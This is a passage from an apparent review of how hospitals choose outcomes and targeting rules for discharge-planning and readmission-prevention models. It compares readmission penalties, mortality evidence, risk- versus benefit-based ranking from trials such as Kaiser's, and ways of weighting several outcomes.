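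Medicare accounts for deaths in a separate programme, Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, which withholds 2% of hospitals' base payments and redistributes the money according to their scores on measures that include death within 30 days of admission. Southside might therefore gain under one programme and lose under the other. A hospital that builds its planner around the readmission penalty alone leaves out Medicare's incentive to reduce deaths.

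### Whether the penalties raised mortality

Readmissions fell after Congress announced the programme, and two large studies published in 2018 reached different conclusions about whether deaths rose as a result.

Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, examined 8.3 million hospital stays for heart failure, heart attack and pneumonia. They divided April 2005 to March 2015 into four 30-month periods, two before the program was announced, one between the announcement and the first penalties, and one after penalties began. They compared how much mortality in the 30 days after discharge changed from each period to the next. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

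| Condition | Before the programme | After the announcement | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| Heart attack | +0.18 | −0.08 | No significant change |

After the announcement, heart failure mortality rose by 0.22 points more than expected from the earlier trend (0.49 − 0.27). The excess for pneumonia was also 0.22 points, and it reached 0.40 once penalties began. Most of the increase was among patients who died without being readmitted, who count as successes under the readmission measure.

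Khera and colleagues studied about 9.2 million hospital stays for the same three conditions from 2006 to 2014. They calculated a risk-adjusted death rate for every month and checked whether the trend changed when the programme was announced or when penalties began. The trend in heart failure readmissions changed sharply in 2010, from almost flat to a fall of 0.085 points a month. The trend in deaths after discharge did not change significantly for any condition. Deaths after heart failure had been rising since 2007, three years before the announcement, and Khera and colleagues concluded there was no evidence that the programme had raised mortality.

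For heart failure, the two sets of results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Khera and colleagues estimated that the monthly rise in mortality steepened by 0.006 points after the announcement (95% confidence interval −0.002 to 0.015). Over 30 months, that change would put average mortality about 0.09 points above the old trend, and the upper limit would put it about 0.23 points above. The 0.22-point increase that Wadhera and colleagues found is just inside that range, so the monthly analysis was too imprecise to exclude an effect that large.

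The results for pneumonia do conflict. The monthly analysis is consistent with an increase of at most about 0.03 points after the announcement, far below 0.22. The two teams also disagree about the years before the programme. Khera and colleagues found deaths after pneumonia already rising by 0.005 points a month, or 0.15 points every 30 months, while Wadhera and colleagues found a rise of only 0.04 points. The teams adjusted for patients' health differently and started their data at different dates, and either difference might contribute to the gap.

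Hospitals may also have begun to send home some patients who would earlier have died on the ward, which would raise deaths after discharge without changing the total. Between 2006 and 2014, the share of heart failure patients who died in hospital fell from 4.3% to 3.5%. Both studies offer some support for this explanation. Khera and colleagues found that combined risk-adjusted deaths in hospital or within 30 days of discharge fell for all three conditions. Wadhera and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths within 45 days of admission after penalties began.

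The main difficulty is that the programme began nationwide at once, so neither team had a comparable group of unaffected hospitals. Medicare claims also lack the cause of death and most details of end-of-life care. A rise in deaths among patients who were not readmitted could mean that hospitals turned away people who needed a bed, or that more people chose to die at home. Wadhera and colleagues called for more research before anyone blamed the policy. In 2018, the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, found no link between the programme and mortality. Some of Khera's co-authors work at the Yale centre that developed the readmission measure for CMS, so they have both expertise in it and a stake in its reputation.

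The evidence does not establish that the penalties caused deaths. But researchers had to look beyond the readmission measure to investigate the question, and that matters more to someone choosing an outcome. If deaths at home had risen steeply, the measure would have shown an improvement.

### Observation stays around day 30

Hospitals could also lower their readmission rates by keeping returning patients under observation. Albritton, Belnap and Savitz (2017), in *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program on the Duration of Observation Stays*, tested for one sign of this. A hospital has a reason to avoid admitting a patient on day 30 after discharge but not on day 31, although the patient should be no different medically. If the penalties lead hospitals to prolong observation, observation stays should become abruptly shorter on day 31.

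The study used 19,815 observation stays at 419 hospitals by heart failure patients who returned 6 to 55 days after discharge. It fitted one line to the length of stays up to day 30 and another to stays from day 31, then measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off. Across all hospitals, stays were 0.47 hours longer just before the cut-off (confidence interval −0.17 to 1.10). They were one hour longer at hospitals that paid no penalties (0.14 to 1.85), with no clear gap at hospitals that did.

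Albritton and colleagues conclude that the programme lengthened observation at some hospitals, perhaps because those that avoid penalties work harder to avoid them. The evidence for this is weak, because the one-hour gap was no longer statistically significant when they used more flexible curves or only the days closest to the cut-off. They also found no jump in the number of observation stays or readmissions at day 30, which is evidence against hospitals reclassifying many patients at the last moment. This test would not detect a hospital that put more returning patients under observation regardless of the day.

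A later study by Wadhera and other colleagues, published in the BMJ in 2019, addressed that wider possibility by counting every kind of return to hospital within 30 days. Total returns rose slightly between 2012 and 2015 for the conditions then subject to penalties, because emergency visits and observation stays together grew by more than readmissions fell. The fall in readmissions therefore overstates how many more patients stayed away from hospital. This does not prove that hospitals were avoiding penalties, because better outpatient treatment could also replace some admissions.

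### What changed in July 2026

CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* rule (2026), issued on 31 July, extends the Medicare penalty to readmissions after sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals will first receive two years of confidential reports showing how the new measure would affect their payments. The measure will count toward penalties from fiscal year 2030, which begins in October 2029. The American Hospital Association notes that CMS allowed an extra year before the measure affects payment.

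The same rule adopts a measure of advance care planning, in which patients say what treatment they would want if they became unable to speak for themselves. This brings patients' wishes into Medicare's quality data, but the incentive is much weaker. The measure, which also applies from fiscal year 2030, belongs to a programme that pays hospitals for reporting. Under that programme, a hospital loses a quarter of its annual payment increase if it fails to report, but nothing if it reports a poor result. A designer who prioritised outcomes by their financial effect on hospitals would therefore still put readmission first.

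### Alternative outcomes

To compare some alternatives, suppose that every patient at the two invented hospitals goes home at first, each readmission lasts six days, each death takes away 15 of the 30 days on average, and there are no emergency visits or observation stays.

| Outcome | Northside | Southside | Better hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 22% | 20% | Southside |
| Readmission or death | 27% | 29% | Northside |
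| Days back in acute care, per 100 patients | 132 | 120 | Southside |
| Days alive and at home, per patient | 27.5 | 27.0 | Northside |

The smallest change is to count readmission or death as a single outcome, as the discharge model by Chang and colleagues already does. A death at home then no longer counts as a success. However, the combined outcome treats a death and a two-night readmission as equally bad, and because readmissions are more common, they make up most of the total.

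CMS's measure of excess days in acute care adds up the time patients spend in emergency departments, under observation and in unplanned readmissions during the 30 days after discharge, then compares the total with the number of days expected at an average hospital. The measure still counts patients whom a hospital places under observation instead of readmitting, and it gives long returns more weight than short ones. Hospitals must report it for some conditions, and the July 2026 rule adds diabetes, but it does not affect the readmission penalty. It also does not count death as a harm. A patient who dies uses no more hospital days, and adjusting for her shorter time at risk accounts only for the missing time.

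The measure "days alive and at home" treats days after death, in hospital or in a nursing facility as time lost. *Cross-sectoral follow-up after hospital discharge from a geriatric ward*, a trial protocol, keeps readmission as its main outcome but adds the related measure of days out of hospital, partly because deaths distort it less. How much a death counts depends heavily on the length of follow-up. A death on day 29 subtracts one day from a 30-day total, the same as a night in hospital, while a death in the first month subtracts more than 330 days from a one-year total.

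This measure also favours home over a nursing facility. For the 82-year-old woman with heart failure, it does so strongly, with 26 expected days at home if she goes home and 6 if she goes to a facility. These figures would favour home even if she were lonely and frightened there and preferred the facility. A hospital that adopts the measure treats time at home as good for every patient, which is true of many but not all.

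Patient-reported outcomes, such as the EQ-5D or the goals that the Dutch researchers recorded, come closer to what patients want but are the hardest to obtain. Old records rarely contain them, so a hospital may have to collect answers for a year or more before it can train a model. People who have died cannot answer, and the sickest survivors often don't, so a harmful plan can look good. The intensive-care model described earlier was tested only on survivors, so a planner using such a model would need a separate estimate of the chance of death.

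For the decision about the woman with heart failure, a better starting point than readmission would probably be days alive and at home, counted over at least 90 days, with deaths reported separately. Hospitals can calculate this measure from claims and death records. It still needs a check against what patients say, for the reason just given.

### Reading the cases behind the number

A team that is unsure about an outcome can read the charts of patients who had it. *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (Vossler, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Zuckerberg San Francisco General, a public hospital, that used a large language model to read patients' notes and suggest avoidable causes of long stays and readmissions. The project looked for ways to improve care and did not predict risk, but the team still had to decide which readmissions mattered.

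They began with all unplanned readmissions within 30 days. When they reviewed cases, many were hard to judge or "less clinically relevant", including returns for COVID-19 and for rare diseases that the reviewers did not know well. They narrowed the target to four conditions that CMS highlights: heart failure, heart attack, pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. In their parallel work on long stays, they changed the goal after repeated discussion, because they realised that the clinicians cared about how smoothly patients moved through each stage of care rather than the total length of stay.

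For each of the two projects, experts spent less than five hours reviewing 20 charts or fewer while the team refined its definitions. A hospital could do the same before training a readmission model. But the new target partly reflects the reviewers' expertise and Medicare's list of conditions. The team's reasons for leaving patients with rare diseases out of a chart review would be poor reasons to exclude them from a discharge-planning tool, since they may benefit just as much from a better discharge.

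Reading charts also does not produce a reliable label for avoidable readmissions. Five experts looked at the same evidence and rated, on a five-point scale, whether each of 20 suggested causes had contributed to the patient's return. Pairs of reviewers differed by at least two points in 27.5% of comparisons.

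## Ranking patients by risk or by expected benefit

Once a hospital has chosen an outcome to prevent, such as readmission, it has to decide which patients to help. A case manager can call only so many people a week, and many hospitals start with those at highest predicted risk. This makes sense if the calls help those patients most, but they may not. A man with advanced heart and kidney disease may be readmitted whatever anyone does, while a woman who has just started insulin may stay well if a pharmacist explains the doses.

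Predicted benefit is the estimated change in a patient's risk if she receives a given intervention:

predicted benefit = risk without the intervention − risk with it.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 places in a follow-up programme and two groups of patients who could fill them.

| Group | Risk without the programme | Risk with it | Predicted benefit | Readmissions prevented by 1,000 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
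| Higher risk | 40% | 39% | 1 point | 10 |
| Lower risk | 20% | 16% | 4 points | 40 |

Ranking by risk gives every place to the first group, whose patients are twice as likely to be readmitted, and prevents 10 readmissions. Giving the places to the second group instead, as ranking by benefit does, prevents 40.

Benefit is much harder to estimate than risk. A hospital can check its predicted risks by waiting 30 days, but it can never observe both results that the formula compares, because each patient either gets the programme or doesn't. Researchers have to compare patients who got the programme with similar patients who didn't, and any unrecorded difference between the groups can distort the estimate. Small errors also matter more, because an error of two percentage points hardly changes a risk of 40% but is twice the benefit in the higher-risk group.

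### The Transitions Program at Kaiser Permanente

The most detailed evidence comes from Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system that insures and treats its own members. In January 2016, its hospitals began to introduce the Transitions Program, a month of telephone support after discharge. Every morning, software calculates the chance that each patient being discharged will have an unplanned readmission or die within 30 days. It uses how ill the patient was on admission (based on laboratory tests and similar measures), chronic conditions, length of stay, recent admissions, and whether the patient is to receive full resuscitation if their heart stops.

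If the risk is 25% or more, a case manager calls the patient within two days of discharge to go over the instructions, arranges a visit to their own doctor, and then calls weekly. Patients at 45% or more are supposed to get more frequent calls. Kaiser's managers chose both thresholds to match the staff they had. Clinicians could also ask to enroll a patient below 25%, for example because she was homeless, and did so for 1.3% of low-risk discharges.

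Marafino, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions*, studied 1.5 million discharges from before and after the programme reached each of 21 hospitals. They compared the change in readmissions among patients above the 25% threshold with the change among patients below it, who still received usual care. The programme appeared to lower the readmission rate by 2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1), from about 27%. Comparing patients just above and just below the threshold gave a similar estimate of 2.7 points. Deaths did not change overall. Case managers enrolled only 36% of the patients assigned to them, so the effect on those who took part may have been larger.

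The effect seemed weaker among the sickest patients. The odds ratio for readmission, where 1 means no effect, was 0.91 overall (0.89 to 0.93) and 0.97 among patients above the 45% threshold (0.89 to 1.06). These intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance. Readmissions also did not clearly drop at the threshold, but this is weak evidence about the programme's effect because patients on both sides were in the programme. They also had a similar number of contacts, averaging 5.8 above the threshold and 5.6 below it.

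### The forecast of a fourfold gain

If the programme helped the sickest patients less, Kaiser might prevent more readmissions by offering it to others. Patients with a risk below 25% accounted for 63% of readmissions because there were so many of them. In *Predicting preventable hospital readmissions with causal machine learning*, Marafino, Schuler and colleagues (2020) used the same records to estimate each patient's benefit. Their method, a causal forest, repeatedly divides patients into small groups whose responses to the programme differ as much as possible, then compares treated and untreated patients within each group. The estimated benefit was largest for patients with a risk of about 15% to 35% and shrank towards zero at higher risks.

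The team then forecast what would happen if Kaiser grouped patients by risk and treated those with the largest predicted benefit in each group. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the full comparison.

| Patients treated | Number treated per year | Readmissions prevented per year | Patients treated to prevent one |
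|---|---|---|---|
| All with a risk of 25% or more | 39,985 | 1,210 | 33 |
| Top 10% by benefit in each band | 18,993 | 1,461 | 13 |
| Top 20% by benefit in each band | 39,648 | 2,478 | 16 |
| Top 50% by benefit in each band | 102,534 | 4,458 | 23 |

With the same number of places as the existing programme, the new approach could prevent about twice as many readmissions. The paper's headline figure, nearly four times as many, comes from the last row, which requires about two and a half times as many places. Going from the top 20% to the top 50% adds 62,886 patients and prevents 1,980 more readmissions. That is one for every 32 added patients, which is hardly better than ranking by risk.

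A more serious problem is that Kaiser had not assigned the programme to anyone below 25%. About four-fifths of the patients in the top-20% plan would come from below that threshold, so most of the forecast extrapolates from sicker people. The researchers argued that this was reasonable because no single characteristic decided which side of the threshold a patient fell on. The causal forest also agreed closely with their separate evaluation of the programme (1,246 readmissions prevented against 1,210), but that check covered only patients above 25%. The researchers acknowledged that a randomised experiment would give better evidence, and proposed a trial comparing the two ways of choosing patients.

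### The randomised evaluation

Kaiser next offered the programme to some lower-risk patients. To choose them, its researchers built a Predicted Benefit Intervention score from two outcome models with the same inputs. One model estimates a patient's risk without the programme and the other her risk with it, using records from roughly 300 days before and after the programme reached each hospital. If the models give a patient risks of 14% and 11%, her predicted benefit is 3 percentage points. Each hospital set its score threshold according to how many patients its staff could call.

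*Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning* (Marafino, Plimier and colleagues, September 2025) reports the results of a randomised trial. Between May and December 2022, 19 hospitals randomly assigned 9,959 patients to the programme or to usual care. These patients had low predicted risk, with a median of about 13%, but high predicted benefit. Within 30 days, 7.7% of the programme group and 8.2% of the usual-care group had an unplanned readmission (risk ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.07). The data are therefore compatible with no effect, as well as with a fall of up to about 1.5 percentage points or a rise of up to about 0.6 points.

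The trial was too small to be conclusive. The researchers planned for about 9,000 patients, which they expected to give an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative reduction. But only 8% of patients returned, and at that rate, by a standard calculation, the trial would have needed more than 30,000 patients for the same chance.

Even so, the result makes the earlier forecast look much too optimistic. The top-20% plan implied an average benefit of about 6 points per patient, four times the largest reduction within the trial's confidence interval. The trial was not a direct test of the forecast, because it used a different score and a narrower definition of readmission. But most patients in the forecast were also low-risk, and it is hard to see how the average could reach 6 points if they gained so little.

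The trial also did not test whether ranking by benefit works better than ranking by risk. It compared the programme with usual care among patients who had all qualified on the benefit score. Even if the programme had clearly helped these patients, it might have helped low-risk patients with poor benefit scores just as much. To compare the rankings, Kaiser would have to assign some patients or hospitals to each method and give both methods the same number of programme places.

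### Closed referrals

Case managers did not call every patient the computer referred. They could close a referral after reviewing it, but the researchers still counted the patient in the programme group, which diluted any effect. Many patients also declined to enrol. When the researchers removed patients who were unlikely to take part, in both groups, the risk ratio for readmission was almost the same, at 0.95.

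The case managers mostly closed referrals because the patient already had a similar service, such as home health care, or needed something more specialised. Their notes include "with active Home Health orders" and a reference to active alcohol abuse. Marafino and colleagues suggest that some closures may reflect a mild reluctance to follow an algorithm. Judging by the recorded reasons, a more likely explanation is that the score lacked relevant information. Its inputs do not include home health orders, and a patient who already has a nurse visiting probably gains less from a weekly call. Closing a referral is a kind of override, but nothing in these reasons suggests that the case managers cared less than the score's designers about preventing readmission.

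### The fall in readmissions over time

The researchers put more weight on a second result, the ratio of actual readmissions to the number expected from patients' risk scores. This ratio was 0.97 in the three years before the trial, 0.79 during it and 0.81 in the six months afterwards, when every eligible patient entered the programme. They interpreted the fall as evidence of a lasting benefit.

The timing doesn't support that interpretation. About half of the patients in the trial received usual care, and their readmission rate was only half a point higher. If the two groups had the same expected rate, as randomisation should roughly ensure, the ratio was already about 0.81 among patients in usual care. When Kaiser then extended the programme to everyone eligible, the ratio did not fall further, so most of the improvement must have another cause. The earlier period included the first two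 years of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the patients or their care may have changed in ways the risk score did not capture.

A comparison without randomisation can be badly misleading, as Kaiser's own records show. Before the trial, staff referred some similar low-risk patients to the programme, and 12.5% of them returned or died within 30 days, compared with 9.9% of those not referred. Adjusting for recorded differences narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it. The most likely explanation is that staff chose patients they were worried about, not that the phone calls did harm.

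### Evidence from other health systems

*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) directly compared the two rankings among 9,266 Medicaid patients in Washington State, all from the 30% at highest risk. In September 2024, one group of clinics began calling patients in order of predicted benefit, while another continued to use predicted risk. The care teams did not know which method had produced their lists.

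Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit selected very different patients. The top thirds of the two rankings overlapped by only 20.4%, about what two unrelated rankings might produce, or less. Ranking by benefit favoured patients with newer illnesses, refused prescriptions or recent trouble affording food, while ranking by risk favoured those with many chronic conditions and frequent hospital use. After clinics switched to ranking by benefit, they had 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 patients per month than expected, a reduction of about half.

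That is a surprisingly large effect for a change in the order of calls. Care teams reached only 31% of the patients, and the estimated effect on those patients accounts for roughly two-thirds of the total reduction. The rest would have to come from people the teams never reached, which suggests that something else may have changed at those clinics. The clinics were not randomly assigned, and all but one of the study's authors work for Waymark, the company that ran the service and could profit from the algorithm. The results justify running a randomised comparison, but they are weak evidence that the gain would be as large elsewhere.

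A model can also rank risk very well without showing whom to help. *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* (Po, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built at a Taiwanese hospital from 2017 records and tested on 21,081 discharges from 2018. The readmission rate was 6.5% in the lowest of its four risk tiers and 81.1% in the highest. The model's AUC was 0.816, compared with 0.527 for the hospital's existing warning flag.

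Much of this performance came from patients whose original stay was coded as a planned admission or discharge, 74% of whom returned within 30 days. The records did not show which returns were planned, but many of these patients' returns probably were. A patient due back for scheduled treatment has a very high risk of readmission, but a nurse should not try to prevent that readmission. When the researchers excluded the stays coded as planned and refitted the model, the AUC fell to 0.726.

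Po and colleagues distinguish risk from benefit. They describe earlier patients who received services such as remote monitoring, none of whom the model had selected. The 43 monitored patients spent an average of 9.5 days in hospital in the three months before they enrolled and 3.5 in the three months after. There was no comparison group, and people who enrol after a period of poor health often improve anyway. The researchers recommend first running the model with its scores hidden from clinicians, then testing the nurses' response in a controlled study.

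### When ranking by risk is reasonable

Risk and benefit give the same order when an intervention removes the same share of everyone's risk. If a programme prevents 10% of readmissions in every group, a 40% risk falls by 4 percentage points and a 20% risk falls by 2. The heart failure system described by Bayati and colleagues relied on this kind of assumption. Risk and benefit also give the same order in liver transplantation. Doctors give priority to patients with a high MELD score, which predicts death within three months, and the sickest patients gain the most years of life from a transplant. The order can reverse in joint replacement, because a patient who dies within a year of surgery may have little time to benefit from the new joint.

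Ranking by risk may also be the best a hospital can do with its data. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) reanalysed five randomised trials, which tested cash grants, job training, small school classes, acupuncture for headaches and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited more on average, though with wide variation. When the researchers simulated very accurate estimates of benefit by giving the model part of the outcome in advance, ranking by benefit did much better than ranking by risk. But the data in most of the trials were not good enough to produce such estimates. A hospital launching a new programme has even less data on its benefits, since nobody has yet received it.

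There is also a moral argument for ranking by risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that this ranking can fit common ideas about who deserves help. In the invented hospital, it would prevent 10 readmissions among the sicker patients instead of 40 among the others. A hospital could defend that choice if it valued preventing a readmission in the sicker group more than four times as much as preventing one in the other group. Sharma and Wilder found that ranking by benefit usually remained better even when they gave extra weight to people at high risk, if the estimates of benefit were accurate.

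A hospital that ranks patients by expected benefit can still recognise the needs of those who miss out. Someone unlikely to benefit from telephone calls, for example, may still need specialist or palliative care. In *Learning Who Benefits Most*, Zaccagnino, Girolamo and colleagues (2026) propose a system that separately records a patient's level of need, her expected benefit from each service and the allocation of places. If she misses a place because the service is full, her recommendation and recorded need stay in the system. If too few comparable patients have had any suitable service, the system refers the case to staff. The researchers have so far tested it only with simulated outcomes, partly using real Italian patient records.

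### What a benefit score still leaves out

A patient's expected benefit depends on the outcome being measured. Kaiser's causal forest estimated that the programme would raise the chance of readmission for some patients who were very ill at discharge, by up to 2.5 points in one set of examples. The researchers suggest that some of these readmissions may have been necessary, because case managers had told patients which symptoms should bring them back. If so, ranking patients by the predicted effect on readmission would treat the result of good advice as harm and move those patients down the list. The researchers therefore warn that the effect on readmission alone may not be enough for choosing patients, and recommend including deaths and other outcomes.

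The same limit applies to the 82-year-old woman with heart failure. The nursing facility has a predicted benefit of 6 points over home, so a planner that ranks plans by benefit still recommends it and still leaves out her days at home and her costs. The score also does not include coverage, so it could put her first in line for a service that her insurance will not pay for.

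## Combining several outcomes in one objective

A planner can weigh days at home and costs alongside readmission only if someone decides how much each counts. Designers can combine the outcomes in a weighted utility function, set a level of risk at which staff should act, put hard limits on some outcomes, or show clinicians the predictions for each plan without a combined score. All of these methods depend on judgements about what matters, but they differ in who makes those judgements and how easily others can check them.

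### How many days at home a readmission is worth

A weighted utility function converts every outcome into a common unit. With days at home as the unit, a simple version is

utility = expected days at home − k × chance of readmission,

where k is the number of days at home that the patient would give up to avoid one readmission. For the 82-year-old woman with heart failure, the facility costs 20 days at home and lowers the chance of readmission by 6 percentage points. It scores higher only if 0.06 × k is more than 20, which means that k must be more than about 333 days. Including her costs raises the figure. If $200 counts for as much as one day at home, the facility's extra $800 equals four more days, and the break-even value becomes 24 / 0.06 = 400.

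The expected days at home already account for time back in hospital, so the 333 days have to reflect the other harms of a readmission, such as distress and lost strength. A few patients might rate those harms that highly, but a planner that minimises readmission treats every patient as if they did. It would choose the facility even if that lowered the risk of readmission by only one percentage point.

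The calculation also shows whether better predictions could change a woman's best plan. If the true difference in risk were 12 points, the break-even value would fall to about 167 days, leaving costs aside. A woman who would give up 200 days to avoid a readmission should then choose the facility instead of home, so the model's accuracy matters a good deal for her. A woman who would give up only 30 days should choose the facility only if it lowered her risk by at least 67 points. Her risk at home is only 22%, so no improvement in the model would change her best plan.

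A formula this simple has faults. It gives the fourth week at home the same value as the first, and it lets enough of one outcome make up for any loss of another. It also gives zero weight to any goal the designers leave out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show how harmful such an omission can become. In their mathematical model, a person values several things that compete for limited resources, and a machine keeps improving a score that covers only some of them. The machine gradually takes resources away from everything the score leaves out. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the person eventually ends up worse off than at the start, with no limit on the loss if the omitted things can get bad enough. In one of their examples, the person's welfare rises at first, because the score covers two things she values, but later falls below its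 starting level.

A planner can do only limited damage when it has just two destinations to choose from. The theorem is more relevant to the home-care planner of Laschet and colleagues, which searched a very large number of combinations of services for the lowest predicted risk.

### Asking patients for the weights

Health economists use three main methods to find out how people value health. In a time trade-off, an interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given condition. If the answer is eight, the condition scores 0.8. In a standard gamble, the person compares living in the condition for certain with a treatment that either restores full health or kills. If she would accept the treatment only when its chance of success is at least 90%, the condition scores 0.9.

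The standard gamble and the time trade-off often give different scores for the same condition. Many people dislike gambling with their lives, which raises standard gamble scores. In a time trade-off, some people refuse to give up any lifetime, and answers can depend on the number of years in the question. An 82-year-old may find a choice about the next ten years unrealistic, and neither method is well suited to a decision about the next 30 days.

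A discrete choice experiment comes closer to that decision. Each person chooses between pairs of invented plans that differ in several respects, and a statistical model finds the weights that best explain the choices. Suppose the weights are +0.05 for each day at home and −0.10 for each percentage point of readmission risk. Avoiding one point of risk is then worth two days at home, and avoiding a whole readmission is worth 200. For the woman with heart failure, going home would add 20 × 0.05 = 1.0 for days at home and subtract 6 × 0.10 = 0.6 for readmission risk, so it would score higher.

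People who face many such pairs may simplify the task by looking at only one feature. Their answers also depend on which features the researchers included, and their priorities may change once they are ill.

The weights are usually averages, too. If half of a hospital's patients would give up 50 days at home to avoid a readmission and the other half would give up 600, the average is 325. A planner using that average to choose between the two plans above would send everyone home, including the half who would prefer the facility.

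With a single patient, a clinician can skip the weights and ask her whether she would spend 20 more of the next 30 days in a nursing facility to lower her chance of returning to hospital from 22% to 16%. Her answer may still depend on the wording, since an 84% chance of staying out of hospital sounds better than a 16% chance of going back. But the question concerns her own situation, and she can answer it without imagining her death.

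### Thresholds and net benefit

A risk threshold also implies a weight, as in the earlier example of surgery for ovarian tumours. Suppose staff refer every patient whose predicted risk of readmission is above 20% to a support programme. Among patients at exactly 20%, one in five would be readmitted and four would not. If the hospital considers referral just worthwhile for these patients, it accepts four unnecessary referrals for each readmission it catches, and so treats an unnecessary referral as one quarter as bad as a missed readmission. At a threshold of 10% the ratio is one ninth, and at 50% the two errors are treated as equally bad. A committee that chose 20% because it had enough nurses for that many patients may not realise that it also chose how to weigh these errors.

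Net benefit uses the same ratio to compare models:

net benefit = needed referrals / all patients − (unnecessary referrals / all patients) × threshold / (1 − threshold).

Suppose 160 of 1,000 patients would be readmitted, and a model with a 20% threshold flags 300 patients, including 90 of those 160. Its net benefit is 0.090 − 0.210 × 0.25 = 0.0375. Referring nobody scores zero, and referring everybody scores 0.160 − 0.840 × 0.25 = −0.05, so the model is worth using. At a 10% threshold, referring everybody would score about 0.07, because unnecessary referrals would count for much less.

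Like ranking patients by risk, the formula ignores whether the programme could have prevented the readmission.

Taseen and Ethier (2021), in *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, used net benefit in a case where staff time determined the threshold. They simulated alerts prompting doctors at two hospital sites in Sherbrooke, Quebec, to discuss goals of care (the treatment a patient would want when seriously ill) with patients likely to die within a year. Of 22,034 hospital stays, 3,773 were by patients who died within a year of admission, and doctors had recorded wishes about resuscitation in 69% of those stays.

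To keep the workload manageable, Taseen and Ethier limited alerts to 10% of admissions, or about six a day. For the best of their four models, this put the threshold at a 48% risk of death. Under the usual formula, that threshold would imply that an unnecessary conversation is almost as bad as a missed one, a weighting nobody had argued for. The researchers instead inferred the weight from doctors' past practice. Doctors had recorded patients' wishes in 2,599 stays by patients who died within a year and in 5,049 stays by patients who survived the year. From this ratio, the researchers concluded that doctors treated a missed conversation as 1.9 times as bad as an unnecessary one.

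With that weight, only two of the four models improved on usual care. Of two models with nearly identical AUCs, 0.80 and 0.79, only one did. The best model had an AUC of 0.85 at both sites, but it took 4.4 alerts to produce one additional useful conversation at the first site and 11.0 at the second, where doctors already recorded patients' wishes more often. All these figures assume every alert leads to a conversation.

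The weight of 1.9 is questionable. It is an average over all the recorded conversations, but a threshold should depend on the least promising case in which doctors still thought a conversation worthwhile. It also reflects doctors' habits and lack of time, not just their values. On the study's figures, all four models would beat usual care if a missed conversation were about 2.5 times as bad as an unnecessary one.

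Patients might prefer a threshold far below 48%. Among those with recorded wishes, most patients with a predicted risk above 10–15% did not want resuscitation, so a conversation would often have mattered to them. A threshold that low would trigger alerts for more than half of admissions. If a hospital does not have the staff for that, it should state that the 48% threshold reflects limited staff time and not a judgement about what patients gain.

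### Hard limits

A hard limit rules out some plans before the planner compares the rest. Limits suit conditions that nobody can or should trade away, such as coverage rules or a patient's refusal of a treatment. Limits are also easy to explain, and they prevent a good score on one outcome from cancelling out an unacceptable result on another.

Fixed limits work badly for outcomes that matter by degrees. Suppose a hospital sets its planner to select the plan with the most days at home among those with a readmission risk of 21% or less. The woman with heart failure has a 22% risk at home, so the planner selects the facility. Raising the limit by one percentage point would give her 20 more days at home. A risk estimate one point lower would have the same effect, and few models are accurate to within one point. For a sicker patient, every plan might exceed the limit, and staff would then need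 another rule.

Designers can reduce this danger by testing each limit. If changing a limit slightly would greatly improve another outcome for many patients, the limit acts as a very heavy weight, and the people responsible for it should know how heavy that weight is.

### Showing the options without a single score

A planner can also leave the final comparison to people. It predicts each outcome for each plan and removes only the dominated plans, those for which another plan is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a study that took this approach to sharing donated livers across the United States. Researchers simulated hundreds of versions of the allocation rules and recorded deaths, regional differences in access and transport distances for each. They could rule out the dominated versions, and they left the choice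 among the others to policymakers.

The method lets patients with the same predictions choose different plans. It also suits choices that a single score cannot represent. Suppose the woman with heart failure cannot decide between home and the facility. If she valued them equally, a small improvement to one, such as an extra day at home, should make her prefer it. If she still cannot decide after that improvement, philosophers call the options incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. A weighted score always produces a winner or a tie, so it would give her a recommendation without showing that the choice was hard.

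As Wang points out, a list of undominated plans doesn't identify hard choices either. A plan that lowers readmission risk by a tenth of a point but reduces time at home by 20 days would stay on the list, although hardly anyone would want it. The list also tends to grow as designers add outcomes, because being best on one outcome is enough to keep a plan on it. A committee setting national policy has months to study such a list, but a doctor discharging six patients before noon may simply choose the usual destination.

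In *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)*, Yu, Dippel and colleagues (2025) tried to make the trade-offs easier to see. They used the records of 30,021 Swedish patients with a first hospital diagnosis of heart failure to build a model that predicts death within a year (AUC 0.804). Patients at high risk would be eligible for a home care programme, and the others would still receive standard hospital care when they got worse. The system plots the effects on patients' quality of life separately from the effects on the provider's costs, so that users don't mistake savings for the provider for benefits to patients.

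Clinicians on the project agreed on the weights, which the paper presents as an example. The table shows the sum of the values they gave to the treatment itself and to wrong predictions. Negative numbers are benefits.

| | Quality of life, home care | Quality of life, standard care | Provider cost, home care | Provider cost, standard care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient dies within a year | −1.0 | +1.0 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
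| Patient survives the year | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

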